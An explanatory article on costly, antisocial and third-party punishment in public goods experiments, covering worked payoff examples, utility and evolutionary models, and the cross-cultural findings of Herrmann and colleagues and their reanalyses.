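# Antisocial and third-party punishment as tests of negative reciprocity

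## What punishment games measure

In a punishment game, people playing for real money can pay to reduce what another player earns, which economists call costly punishment. Economists have run such games since the 1980s, mostly to find out how strangers cooperate when each would do better by leaving the effort to the rest. More recently, researchers have had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the same games. Punishing people who take without giving can keep cooperation going, but punishing people who give removes their reason to continue. The payment looks the same in both cases, and much of the research is about working out the punisher's motive.

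### One round of the game

The usual setting is the public goods game, in which each member of a group can pay into a shared pot that benefits the group but costs the contributor. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, used a version with convenient numbers. Four anonymous players receive 20 tokens each and decide simultaneously how many to put in the pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. A player who contributes *g* tokens therefore earns

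20 − *g* + 0.4 × (total in the pot).

A contributed token returns 0.4 to its owner and 1.6 to the group in total. Each player earns 32 if all four contribute everything, but keeps only 20 if nobody contributes. Yet a player who wants only money does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, because each contributed token loses its owner 0.6.

Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cleo each contribute 20 tokens and Dan contributes none. The pot holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to every player. Ann, Ben and Cleo each finish with 24, while Dan finishes with 44 because he kept his original 20. Dan is a free rider, a group member who contributes little or nothing and still shares the benefit. If he had contributed 20 like the others, everyone would have finished with 32, so he gained 12 tokens by free riding and the other three lost 8 each.

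In the punishment stage, the players see what everyone contributed, and each may assign up to ten deduction points to any other player. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and takes 3 from the target. If Ann assigns five points to Dan, she loses 5 tokens and he loses 15, and the losses are reversed if Dan assigns five points to Ann instead.

| Player | Contribution | Earnings before punishment | If Ann punishes Dan | If Dan punishes Ann |
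|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 24 | 19 | 9 |
| Ben | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Cleo | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Dan | 0 | 44 | 29 | 39 |
| Group | 60 | 116 | 96 | 96 |

The group loses 20 tokens either way, but the incentives differ. When Ann punishes Dan, he ends with 29 tokens, less than the 32 he would have earned by contributing. If he expects the same treatment next time, contributing is now more profitable for him. Four points of punishment would have left him indifferent. If he starts contributing, the group earns 12 tokens more in every later round, enough to recover the loss within two rounds.

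When Dan punishes Ann, by contrast, he discourages contributing. Contributing had already cost her 12 tokens, because she would have earned 36 by keeping her money. If Dan punishes her because she contributed, the cost rises to 27. As Herrmann and colleagues point out, low contributors also have less reason to give more if they expect to be punished for it.

Ann's decision to punish Dan is puzzling because it leaves her with 19 tokens, fewer than the 20 she would have had if nobody in the group had contributed.

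### Negative reciprocity and two cases that test it

One answer is negative reciprocity, which means harming someone in return for harm or unfair treatment received from them. Dan's choice cost Ann 8 tokens, and she punished him for it. *Why social preferences matter* (2002) adds that whether people see an act as hostile depends on the intention behind it as well as on how fair its consequences are, and that a reciprocal person does not act in the hope of later profit. This second condition excludes punishment used as an investment, which looks very similar from outside. If Ann and Dan are going to play together for many rounds, a purely selfish Ann might spend 5 tokens on reforming him because that may earn her 8 tokens in each round that follows.

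Definitions of "strong negative reciprocity" differ. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, define it as incurring costs to punish people who wronged you. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* uses the term for sacrificing resources to punish people who free ride on others. In the public goods game, both definitions apply to the same target, since a free rider wrongs every member who contributed. The plain version of the game is therefore a poor test of motive, because Ann's five points are consistent with either settling a personal grievance or enforcing a rule that everybody should contribute.

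Two kinds of case help to separate them.

The first is antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who contributed as much as the punisher or more. Dan's five points against Ann are an example. She had not harmed him in that round, and her 20 tokens had paid him 8. If players like Dan punish players like Ann, they probably have some motive other than responding to bad treatment. But if Ann had fined Dan earlier, his five points could be revenge, which is itself a form of negative reciprocity, so the test is cleanest when the two players have no history.

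The second is third-party punishment, which comes from a bystander whose payoff the act did not affect, whereas second-party punishment comes from the person the act harmed. The ordinary public goods game has no bystanders, because free riding lowers the earnings of everyone else in the group. Experimenters therefore add an outsider who watches other people play and can spend his or her own money to fine them. This design establishes that the punisher is not returning a harm that he or she suffered. Fehr and Fischbacher, in *Social norms and human cooperation* (2004), make the stronger claim that such an outsider, anonymous and with no future dealings with the players, has no reason to punish unless someone has broken a social norm, a shared standard of how people ought to behave. That slightly overstates the case, because the outsider might simply resent a free rider for ending up rich.

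Knowing whether the target was a free rider or a cooperator, and whether the punisher was a victim or a bystander, helps explain an act of punishment. A victim who punishes a free rider may be retaliating, enforcing a norm, or both. A bystander who punishes a free rider has no injury to avenge, so enforcement is the likelier motive. When the target is a cooperator, there is normally no victim, only people who profited from the contribution and people who watched. Neither personal retaliation nor enforcement of a norm of contributing explains this kind of punishment very well.

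### How costly punishment became an explanation of cooperation

The experiments that made punishment central to the subject dealt little with antisocial punishment. The economists Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested 112 students at the University of Zurich. Their game had the same four players, 20 tokens and return of 0.4, but punishment had a different cost and effect. Each point removed a tenth of the target's first-stage earnings, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point up to 30 tokens for ten.

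If all players care only about money and know this about one another, the punishment stage should make no difference. Nobody will pay to punish, so free riders have nothing to fear, and contributions should be zero with or without it. Fehr and Gächter compared ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in two arrangements. In one, the same four people stayed together throughout. In the other, the experimenters removed the investment motive by reshuffling a session of 24 people into new groups every round, so that a player who reformed a free rider could hardly expect to benefit.

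In the reshuffled groups, the average contribution was 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In the fixed groups, the averages were 7.5 and 17.0. Of the people in fixed groups, 82.5 percent contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment, and 53 percent contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced punishment and fell in the first round after they withdrew it, which suggests that many players foresaw what others would do.

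Punishment fell mostly on low contributors. In the fixed groups, people who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, which removed more than two thirds of their earnings for the round. People who had contributed less than the full amount were punished on 125 occasions in these groups, and after 89 percent of those occasions they contributed more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Fehr and Gächter (1999), the longer working-paper version of the study, reports that groups initially lost roughly 40 percent of what they earned without punishment, and gains appeared only as contributions rose and fines became rarer.

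The evidence suggests that punishers were not mainly investing in future gains. The working paper reports two further sessions in which no participant met another twice, and contributions did not differ significantly from those in the reshuffled groups. People kept punishing even in the final round, when it could no longer bring them future gains. Fehr and Fischbacher add that punishment was only slightly, and not significantly, stronger in fixed groups than in changing ones. The difference should be large if investment were the main motive.

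Fehr and Gächter thought that anger was the more likely cause. They asked people to imagine that they had contributed 16 francs to a project, that two others had contributed 14 and 18, and that they then ran into the fourth member, who had contributed 2. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated their negative feelings at 5.7 on average. When the first three contributions were instead 5, 3 and 7 francs, the average rating for the same 2-franc contribution was only 3.8. People were upset by the shortfall relative to the rest of the group, which is also what punishers responded to in the games. This only suggests a link between anger and punishment, because the people who answered the questionnaire had not played in the main experiments, and nobody measured players' anger at the moment they punished.

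In 2002 the two economists published a second set of experiments, again with groups that changed so that no two players met twice. They called the behaviour altruistic punishment because the punisher bears the cost and gains nothing material. If the free rider reforms, the benefit goes to whoever plays with that person next. Cooperation flourished where such punishment was possible and broke down where it was not. This seemed to fill a gap, because kinship, repeated dealings and reputation explain a good deal of cooperation but explain rather badly why people cooperate in large groups with strangers they will not see again. A population could sustain that kind of cooperation if it contained enough people who get angry at free riders and will punish them at a loss to themselves. The idea spread widely, and the economics index EconPapers lists 1,919 citations of the 2000 article.

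### Why a count of punishments is not enough

In the Zurich data, people who contributed more than their group's average were also punished, though much less. Fehr and Gächter list five possible reasons in a footnote, drawn from a questionnaire given after the experiment.

Some of these points were probably mistakes. Players could take money from others but could not reward them, so every mistake shows up as a punishment. Some came from very high contributors who thought that even an above-average contribution was too low. Some players wanted to earn more than the others by whatever means. Some free riders expected the cooperators to punish them and punished the cooperators at the same time, which Fehr and Gächter call spiteful revenge. And some players who had been punished in the previous round guessed that cooperators had done it and punished whoever looked like a cooperator now. Fehr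 and Gächter call this blind revenge, because the experiment concealed who had punished whom and shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so players could easily punish the wrong person.

These motives have very different implications, and the number of points assigned does not distinguish them. How an experimenter defines the target also matters. A player who contributes 12 tokens when the others in the group contribute 20, 5 and 5 is generous compared with the others' average of 10. If the person who gave 20 fines this player, Fehr and Gächter's measure counts the fine as punishment of an above-average contributor. Herrmann and colleagues compare the target with the punisher instead, and would count it as punishment of free riding. Their definition has the advantage of keeping demanding cooperators out of the antisocial category, but that category still includes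 punishment that comes from error, competition and both kinds of revenge.

A competitive motive is especially hard to detect from the totals. Each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target, so five points gain the punisher 10 tokens on the target. Dan is 20 tokens ahead of Ann before any punishment. Taken separately, his five points against her widen his lead to 30, and her five against him narrow it to 10. Even Ann's punishment of Dan, the textbook case of enforcement, could therefore come from a concern mainly with relative standing, the rival motive that gives *Punishment as a Means of Competition* its title. Ruling out that motive requires varying the game, for instance by changing the price of punishment or giving Ann a target who contributed as much as she did.

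Carelessness can also look like aggression. The worked example has twelve possible pairings of a punisher with a target. In three of them, a cooperator punishes Dan. The other nine, six between cooperators and three from Dan towards a cooperator, count as antisocial. Players who assigned points at random would therefore direct three quarters of their punishment at people who contributed as much as they had or more, without bearing anyone ill will. In some of the sixteen participant pools that Herrmann and colleagues studied, people punished such targets as harshly as they punished free riders, but the raw totals are not enough to show why.

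## What formal models predict about who gets punished

A motive gives a definite prediction once it is written as a utility function, a formula for what the player is trying to maximise. For Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan, each formula predicts whom a player with that motive would pay to harm. The price of punishment in their game is one third, meaning that the punisher pays a third of a token for each token taken from the target.

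### Spite and rivalry

Spite means valuing another's loss for its own sake, whatever they did. The simplest way to write it is

utility = own earnings − *s* × (total earnings of the others).

A deduction point that costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target changes the punisher's utility by 3*s* − 1, which is a gain whenever *s* exceeds one third. This change doesn't depend on how much the target contributed. The tenth point adds as much utility as the first, so a player with *s* = 0.5 would assign the maximum to all three other players.

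The same spiteful player never contributes, because a token in the pot costs its owner 0.6 and gives the others 1.2 in total, and the player dislikes both effects. Everyone this player fines has therefore contributed as much or more, so all the fines count as antisocial punishment. But the fines don't depend on how much the target contributed, so the targeting slope, which is the change in punishment received as the target's contribution rises, is zero.

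Concern for relative standing looks like a different motive, but it can come to the same thing. Suppose that a player wants to beat one particular rival:

utility = own earnings + *w* × (own earnings − rival's earnings).

Each punishment point costs the punisher 1 token and gains 2 on the rival, so punishing is worthwhile when *w* exceeds one half. Collecting the terms turns this formula into the spite formula with *s* = *w*/(1 + *w*), and the two players make identical choices when removing a token costs one third of a token. When punishment costs as much as it removes, nobody gains on a rival, so a player who cares only about standing stops punishing, while someone with *s* above 1 keeps punishing.

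The prediction also depends on how standing is measured. If Ann compares herself with the average of the other three, a punishment point doesn't improve her standing, because it lowers both her earnings and their average by 1. If she cares about rank, her best targets are Ben and Cleo, the cooperators level with her, and not the free rider. Giving them one point each would leave her with 22 tokens and them with 21 each, which would make her sole second.

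### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), asked whether a taste for equity in part of the population could explain, among other things, why cooperation holds up when players can punish free riders. In a group of four, their formula is

utility = own earnings − (*α*/3) × (total amount by which others are ahead) − (*β*/3) × (total amount by which others are behind).

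Being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead, so *α* is no smaller than *β*, and *β* lies between 0 and 1.

Dan starts 20 tokens ahead of everyone. If he assigns a point to Ann, his lead over her grows by 2 and his leads over Ben and Cleo shrink by 1 each. Total inequality does not change and Dan is a token poorer, so he has no reason to punish her at any value of *β*. This result is general because, before any fines, whoever contributes less earns more, so the target of antisocial punishment is never richer than the punisher.

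If Ann assigns Dan a punishment point, she narrows his lead over her by 2 tokens but puts Ben and Cleo each 1 ahead of her. These effects cancel, so she has lost a token for nothing, however much she minds being behind. The calculation changes if Ben and Cleo each assign Dan as many points as she does. Her last point then narrows Dan's lead by 2 and also removes the one-token lead she would otherwise have over each of them. It is worth assigning if *α* + *β* exceeds 1.5. Inequity-averse cooperators may thus punish Dan if they expect one another to, but not otherwise. At a price below one third, Ann would punish Dan even if no one else did, provided she were envious enough.

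The formula includes only earnings, so Ann would have the same reason to fine Dan if he had won his extra 20 tokens in a lottery.

### Reciprocity

Reciprocity models make the weight on another person's earnings depend on how that person has behaved. The economist Matthew Rabin published one in 1993, and Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger later adapted the idea to games in which people move in turn. A simplified version is

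utility = own earnings + *y* × (target's kindness) × (target's earnings).

Kindness is what the target gave minus the midpoint of what the target could have given. Dan could have given Ann anything from 0 to 8 tokens through the pot and gave nothing, so his kindness is 0 − 4 = −4. Each punishment point against him changes Ann's utility by 12*y* − 1, so she punishes him if *y* is above one twelfth. Ben gave her 8, so his kindness is +4 and she would rather he earned more. Dan has the same reason to spare the three people who each gave him 8. The targeting slope is negative because punishment falls as contributions rise, and punishment reaches zero before a contribution of 10 tokens.

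The midpoint is a debatable neutral point, because the anger that Fehr and Gächter recorded depended on how much the rest of the group had given.

Bystanders cause this model more trouble. Dan's free riding takes nothing from an outsider, so his kindness towards the outsider is zero and there is nothing to repay. An inequity-averse outsider would punish Dan only for being richer, and would treat a rich contributor the same way. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, proposed a formula that does allow for bystanders, because the weight depends on the other person's character:

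weight on the other's earnings = (*a* + *λb*)/(1 + *λ*).

Here *a* is the player's own regard for others, *b* is the player's belief about the other person's regard for others, and *λ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to that belief. An outsider who watches Dan keep his money may decide that Dan cares less about others than previously thought, which lowers *b* and may make the outsider willing to fine him.

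The drawback is that the weight is negative only if *a* or *b* is negative, so one of the two people must be spiteful or seem spiteful. Free riding is poor evidence of spite, because merely selfish people do it too. The formula can therefore account for ordinary punishment only if there is a lot of spite. Levine's baseline estimates imply that 72 percent of people would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar. If that were right, one would expect far more vandalism than there is.

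Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, observe that the standard models of social preferences, including those of Rabin, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger, and Fehr and Schmidt, predict no punishment of cooperators. This is a little too strong for the reciprocity models, because kindness in them depends on beliefs. Ann's contribution gave Dan 8 tokens, but if he expects her to assign him five punishment points, he expects to lose 15. He can then regard her as unkind on balance and fine her at the same time as she fines him. Without such an expectation, none of these models predicts that a generous person is more likely to be punished than a stingy one.

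### Punishers who must earn their keep

Utility functions take a taste for punishment as given. Evolutionary models test whether people with that taste would last, assuming that higher-earning strategies spread through reproduction or imitation. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) connects the two approaches and traces the punishment of defectors (free riders) to a dislike of having less than others.

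Punishers earn less than people who contribute but don't punish. Suppose Dan doesn't contribute to the common pot and only Ann pays to punish him. If he starts contributing, Ben and Cleo benefit as much as she does. Ben and Cleo are second-order free riders because they contribute to the pot but leave the cost of punishment to others. If strategies that earn more spread, theirs displaces Ann's, and defectors return once the punishers are gone.

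Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, in *Via Freedom to Coercion* (2007), found that punishment can become established if people can opt out of the public goods game. Those who opt out, called "loners", collect a small fixed income. Defectors displace cooperators, loners do better than a population of defectors, and cooperators then displace loners. The cycle repeats until cooperators who punish defectors happen to take over, after which the population tends to stay in that state.

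In that model only cooperators could punish, and they could punish only defectors. Most early models had this restriction, and some recent ones still do, such as those in *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) and *Punishment in bipartite societies* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The restriction may be harmless in studies of how best to fine defectors. But models with it cannot show whether punishment as such promotes cooperation, because they exclude the harmful kind by assumption.

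In 2010 Rand, Armao, Nakamaru and Ohtsuki dropped the restriction in a model of neighbours on a grid. *Punishment does not promote cooperation under exploration dynamics* (Hauser, Nowak and Rand, 2014) reports that cooperators could then no longer invade a population of defectors. In 2011 Rand and Nowak modelled players who cooperate, defect or stand aside as loners, and who each have a fixed rule for whether to punish each of the three types. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 strategies, against four in the older models. They calculated how common each strategy would be in the long run under 100,000 random combinations of costs and returns. Cooperators made up 34 percent of the population on average when nobody could punish, 87 percent when only cooperators could punish and only defectors could be punished, and 34 percent when every kind of punishment was available.

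### Why non-participants punish contributors

Most of the antisocial punishment in Rand and Nowak's results comes from loners. On average, loners who punish cooperators make up 31 percent of the population, while defectors who do so make up 8 percent. Simple arithmetic explains why loners would give up some of their own payoff to punish cooperators in a project they don't join, odd as it seems.

Rand and Nowak illustrate their model with 100 players, groups of five, an income of 1 for loners, and a punishment that costs the punisher 0.3 and takes 1 from the target. If everyone is a loner and one player switches to cooperating, that player has no partners, so there is no game and the player still receives 1. Once there is a second cooperator, the two will sometimes meet and earn 2 each, so cooperation can spread.

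If the loners punish cooperators, the single cooperator meets four of them in every round, loses 4, and ends with −3. Each loner meets the cooperator only about once in 25 rounds, so punishing lowers each loner's payoff by roughly 0.01 per round. The cooperator dies out before finding a partner. This punishment doesn't require anyone to have harmed the loners. For the same reason, defectors benefit from punishing loners, who would otherwise displace them, and cooperators benefit from punishing defectors. Rand and Nowak conclude that punishment is mostly self-interested protection against competitors.

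This protection against cooperators wears off. When no cooperators are around, loners who would punish them earn as much as loners who would not, so the punishing strategy can disappear by chance. Cooperators can then return, and the population keeps cycling.

How much Rand and Nowak's model tells us about people depends on some of its artificial features. Loners can punish players in a game they have declined to join, and when García and Traulsen removed that ability in 2012, punishment supported cooperation again. Hauser and colleagues replied that this result fails when players often try strategies at random, because those players then include as many punishers of cooperators as of defectors. That is nearly true by construction, since half of the available strategies punish each type. Rand and Nowak acknowledge a more serious difficulty. When participation is compulsory, as in most laboratory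 games, their model produces almost nothing but defectors, half of whom punish cooperators, whereas real players cooperate much more.

Rand and Nowak propose that people bring to the laboratory habits suited to a world in which they could opt out. They tested this with 196 people recruited online, a quarter of whom took a fixed payment instead of playing an optional game. In a later compulsory game, those who had opted out spent more than the others on punishing full contributors, and about the same on punishing people who gave nothing. This fits their prediction, although a general distrust of group projects could also produce it.

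### Free riding among antisocial punishers

Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, point out that antisocial punishers face the same free-rider problem as prosocial punishers. A defector who punishes cooperators gives up some payoff to do so, while a neighboring defector who does not punish avoids that loss.

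In one model, players sit on a square grid, belong to overlapping groups of five neighbours, and copy neighbours who earn more. Some cooperators and defectors never punish, while other cooperators punish defectors and other defectors punish cooperators. Both kinds of punishment have the same cost and effect. When contributions to the pot are multiplied by 3.8, clusters of cooperators survive without any punishment, and antisocial punishers have little effect. At a multiplier of 3.0, cooperators need help to survive. If only the two punishing types are on the grid, the punishing defectors win at every combination of fine and cost.

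Adding defectors who do not punish can reverse that outcome. Wherever they border on cooperators, they earn more than the antisocial punishers and take over their territory. The punishing cooperators advance behind them, because they can beat defectors who do not punish. A thin layer of ordinary defectors separates the two punishing types and moves outward until the antisocial punishers are gone, and then the cooperators replace that layer too. Up to a point, this is more likely when punishers lose more of their own payoff by punishing, since that widens the gap between the two kinds of defector. When they lose little, the antisocial punishers may win, or three types may keep replacing one another in a cycle across the grid.

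This could not have happened in Rand and Nowak's main calculation, where new strategies are so rare that the population never contains more than two at once, so no third strategy can undercut the antisocial punishers. But Szolnoki and Perc's result also depends on narrow conditions. It disappears if everyone interacts with everyone, and their grid has no loners. It also requires a large population. In one run with 640,000 players, the punishing cooperators shrank to a single small cluster before they recovered. They would probably have died out in a population the size of a village or a team of software agents.

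*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026) also gives defectors a protective role, but in a model without a grid. Punishers in this model help people in good standing, pass on help they have received, and fine people in bad standing. These punishers can coexist stably with defectors, and if punishment is efficient enough, the population earns more than it would without punishment. Sasaki and Uchida suggest that the defectors also keep out antisocial punishers, but antisocial punishment is not one of the three strategies they analyse.

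In their model, cooperators who help everybody, including defectors, do fall into bad standing and are fined for it. *The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* makes the related argument that conditional cooperators can sustain cooperation by punishing unconditional cooperators. Someone who fines a contributor may therefore be enforcing a stricter rule.

The models differ most in whom they single out, what price they tolerate, and whether the target must have done any harm:

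| Model | Target | Sensitivity to price | Dependence on past harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | Everyone, whatever they contributed | Punishes at any price below *s* | None |
| Standing against a rival | The rival, generous or not | Stops before the price reaches 1 | None |
| Inequity aversion | People who earn more, so mostly free riders | Stops before the price reaches 1, or once the gap closes | None; unequal earnings are enough |
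| Intention-based reciprocity | People who treated the punisher unkindly | Accepts a higher price after worse treatment, even above 1 | Essential |
| Character-based reciprocity (Levine) | People whom the punisher thinks spiteful | Accepts a higher price the worse the target seems | Only as evidence of character |
| All targets allowed (Rand and Nowak) | Whichever type could displace the punisher's own | Weak while the target is rare | None |
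| Neighbours on a grid (Szolnoki and Perc) | Defectors and cooperators, until one kind of punisher dies out | Antisocial punishers do best when punishing is cheap | None |

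## Punishment of cooperators in sixteen participant pools

Standard models of social preferences can hardly account for people who pay to harm a generous stranger. Herrmann and colleagues found such people in all sixteen places where they ran the public goods game. Researchers had largely neglected this behavior, partly because most earlier experiments on punishment took place in Western Europe and the United States, where few people punish cooperators.

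### The same game in sixteen cities

The participants were 1,120 undergraduates, in pools ranging from 40 students in Melbourne to 152 in the Russian city of Samara. They played under the same rules as Ann, Ben, Cleo and Dan. Groups of four, whose members usually did not know one another, stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The students were similar in age and mostly middle class, which makes it harder to attribute differences between cities to education or wealth.

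Players never learned who had fined them, so anyone who wanted revenge had to guess. A free rider would naturally suspect the people who had contributed most.

Herrmann and colleagues averaged spending separately for pairings in which the target had contributed less than the player and those in which the target had contributed at least as much, including pairings in which the player spent nothing. A group of equal contributors offers many chances for antisocial punishment, but its average does not rise unless people use them. The separate averages partly address the problem of careless players, since players who assigned points at random would spend about the same on both kinds of target. In some pools people did spend roughly the same on both, so the averages alone cannot rule out carelessness there.

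Their definition of antisocial punishment can also make a fine look more hostile to cooperation than it was. Suppose that Ann and Ben contribute 20 tokens each, Cleo contributes 4 and Dan contributes nothing. If Dan fines Cleo, the fine is antisocial by this definition, although she gave far less than the group's average of 11. He may want her to contribute more so that he can profit. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers report in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* that the lowest contributor did sometimes fine the second lowest, apparently for this reason. Dan's fine would count as antisocial even if Cleo had contributed nothing, because the definition includes fining someone who contributed the same amount.

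Fu and Putterman, in *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?*, checked how much the definition of antisocial punishment matters by comparing the target's contribution with the group's average instead of with the punisher's. The pools ranked similarly by share of antisocial punishment under both definitions, with a rank correlation of 0.93, so the comparison between cities holds under either.

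Some of the punishment that counts as antisocial led its targets to contribute more. These targets had given less than the group's average but at least as much as the punisher, like Cleo in the example. In the eight pools with the least antisocial punishment, each point against them raised their next contribution by about 0.9 tokens, as much as a point from a more generous player did. In the other eight pools, each point raised it by about 0.2 tokens. Contributions clearly fell only when the target had given at least as much as both the punisher and the group's average, and then by 0.3 to 0.4 tokens per point. Targets could not see who had fined them, so they may have judged the fine by how their own contribution compared with the group's average.

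### Where punishment helped and where it did not

Students in different cities punished free riders similarly, with only weakly significant differences between pools (p = 0.059). Antisocial punishment varied far more (p < 0.001). In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had, and almost nothing punishing people who had contributed more. Players in several other pools punished both about equally.

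The table lists the cities from most to least antisocial punishment. The last column gives the share of players who punished cooperators at all. It combines two categories from the reanalysis in *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (Suleiman and Samid, 2021).

| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Players who punished cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
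| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | 79% |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | 66% |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | 60% |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | 59% |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | 49% |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | 50% |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | 39% |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | 57% |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | 21% |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | 27% |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | 34% |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | 32% |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | 36% |
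| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | 32% |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | 30% |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | 14% |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston, but when punishment was possible, the Boston students contributed almost twice as much. Students in Melbourne contributed the least without punishment and nearly tripled their contributions with it. The chance to punish therefore changed the order of the cities, as well as widening the gap between the highest and lowest average contributions from 6.6 tokens to 12.3.

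Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90 (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites). Contributions were higher with punishment in 11 of the 16 pools, though some of these gains were only weakly significant. Contributions did not change significantly in the other five, though the averages in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh were slightly lower with punishment. Seoul fits the pattern less well because it had more antisocial punishment than most pools, yet its contributions still nearly doubled.

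### Whether the fines lowered contributions

A correlation across sixteen cities does not show that antisocial punishment caused the low contributions. In pools that later punished cooperators heavily, people had already contributed less in the first round, before they had experienced any punishment (rank correlation −0.78). They may have foreseen the punishment, or something else about those pools may have produced both the low contributions and the punishment of cooperators.

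Herrmann and colleagues therefore also compared individual groups, holding first-round contributions constant. For each additional point of average antisocial punishment, a group contributed an average of 2.2 tokens less over the remaining nine rounds. Among groups in the same city, the difference was 1.3 tokens, still highly significant. Because those groups shared a city and a university, this is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation of −0.90. However, a group quarrelling for some other reason might also punish more and contribute less.

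Antisocial punishment was also more common where fines did less to reform free riders. According to Fu and Putterman, after a fine from someone who had contributed more, people in Boston raised their next contribution by 1.6 tokens per point, compared with 0.4 in Muscat. Where cooperators get fined too, free riders have less incentive to reform, and a fine may also carry less moral weight. In the more cooperative pools, a below-average contributor who was fined could assume with about 90 percent accuracy that the fine came from someone who had given more, compared with about 75 percent in the less cooperative pools.

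Low contributions might instead cause antisocial punishment, if people punish anyone who contributes more than is usual in their group. *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* gives some reason to doubt this. The experimenters varied how many people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player does better by not cooperating, and more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. The paper therefore suggests that antisocial punishment may cause the low cooperation in the cross-cultural data. But the pressure to conform may be stronger in larger groups, so the finding might not carry over to the public goods game.

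### How far revenge explains it

Herrmann and colleagues thought revenge was a likely explanation for antisocial punishment in most pools. They tested whether people who had received more punishment in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next, controlling for what the punisher and the target had contributed. They found this relationship when they combined all the pools. In the separate pools, it was significant at the 1 percent level in seven, weakly significant in two, positive but not significant in six, and negative but not significant in one.

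As Suleiman and Samid point out, five of those seven pools are Boston, Nottingham, Bonn, Zurich and St. Gallen, where there was little antisocial punishment to explain. Of the eight pools with the most antisocial punishment, only Samara and Seoul show a significant effect. Sample size probably accounts for some of this, because Samara and Seoul were the largest of the eight, with 152 and 84 students, while the other six had between 44 and 68. But Boston and Nottingham each gave a clear result with 56 students. Revenge may explain much of the antisocial punishment in Boston without explaining why Muscat had so much more.

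Suleiman and Samid also ran the game with 192 students at the University of Haifa, for six rounds with punishment followed by six without. Seventy-two students stayed in fixed groups, and the other 120 never met the same person twice. Spending on punishing cooperators did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, although it would be expected to be lower in the changing groups if low contributors punish cooperators to get even with them. Receiving punishment in one round also did not predict punishing cooperators in the next.

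This counts against revenge, but not decisively, because the changing groups provided only five independent sessions to compare, and people can take blind revenge without meeting the original punisher again.

Being fined also seems to make people more willing to punish in general. In Zurich, 73 percent of players punished nobody after a round in which they were not fined, compared with 47 percent after a round in which they were. Punishment aimed only at cooperators became more common after a fine, but so did punishment aimed only at free riders. A link between fines received and fines given is therefore weaker evidence of revenge against cooperators than it seems.

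Bryson and colleagues note that some of the antisocial punishment occurred in the first round, so it cannot have been revenge for an earlier fine. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, including rivalry, a taste for dominance and do-gooder derogation, which means disliking or punishing unusually generous people because they make others look bad. They did not design their experiment to tell these motives apart.

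### People who punish in both directions

Most participants who punished cooperators also punished free riders, although the term "antisocial punishment" suggests someone who rewards free riding and attacks generosity. Suleiman and Samid sorted all 1,120 students by whom they had punished. About 18 percent punished no one, 40 percent only free riders, 35 percent both free riders and cooperators, and 7 percent only cooperators. In Muscat, 63 percent punished both groups, compared with 11 percent in Boston.

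Suleiman and Samid use the name "norm-keepers" for people who punish both those who contributed more than they did and those who contributed less, on the view that they are punishing deviations from their own contribution. The name may be too generous, because someone who punishes carelessly, or who wants everyone else to have less, would also fine both groups. The four categories cover every player, so someone could apparently qualify as a norm-keeper by fining one higher contributor and one lower contributor over ten rounds.

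Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2020), in *Uncovering the heterogeneity behind cross-cultural variation in antisocial punishment*, found a similar pattern with a more demanding method, a statistical model that groups people by how their punishment responds to contributions. After setting aside the 17.7 percent of participants who never punished, they found two types. One, with 52.0 percent of all participants, punished only free riders, and the other, with 30.3 percent, punished both free riders and cooperators. Because both types punish free riders, differences in the mix of types would explain why antisocial punishment varied so much between cities while punishment of free riders varied so little.

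The 2019 working-paper version, which did not set aside the non-punishers, reports that groups made up entirely of two-way punishers earned an average of 15.0 tokens per person in each round, against 25.5 in groups without any. The 15.0 average is less than the 20 tokens each person started with. Part of the gap between the groups results from the method, because the model sorts people by the fines they impose and every fine lowers earnings. The types seem moderately stable. When Bruhin and colleagues classified the first and last five rounds separately, 76 percent of participants stayed in the same type.

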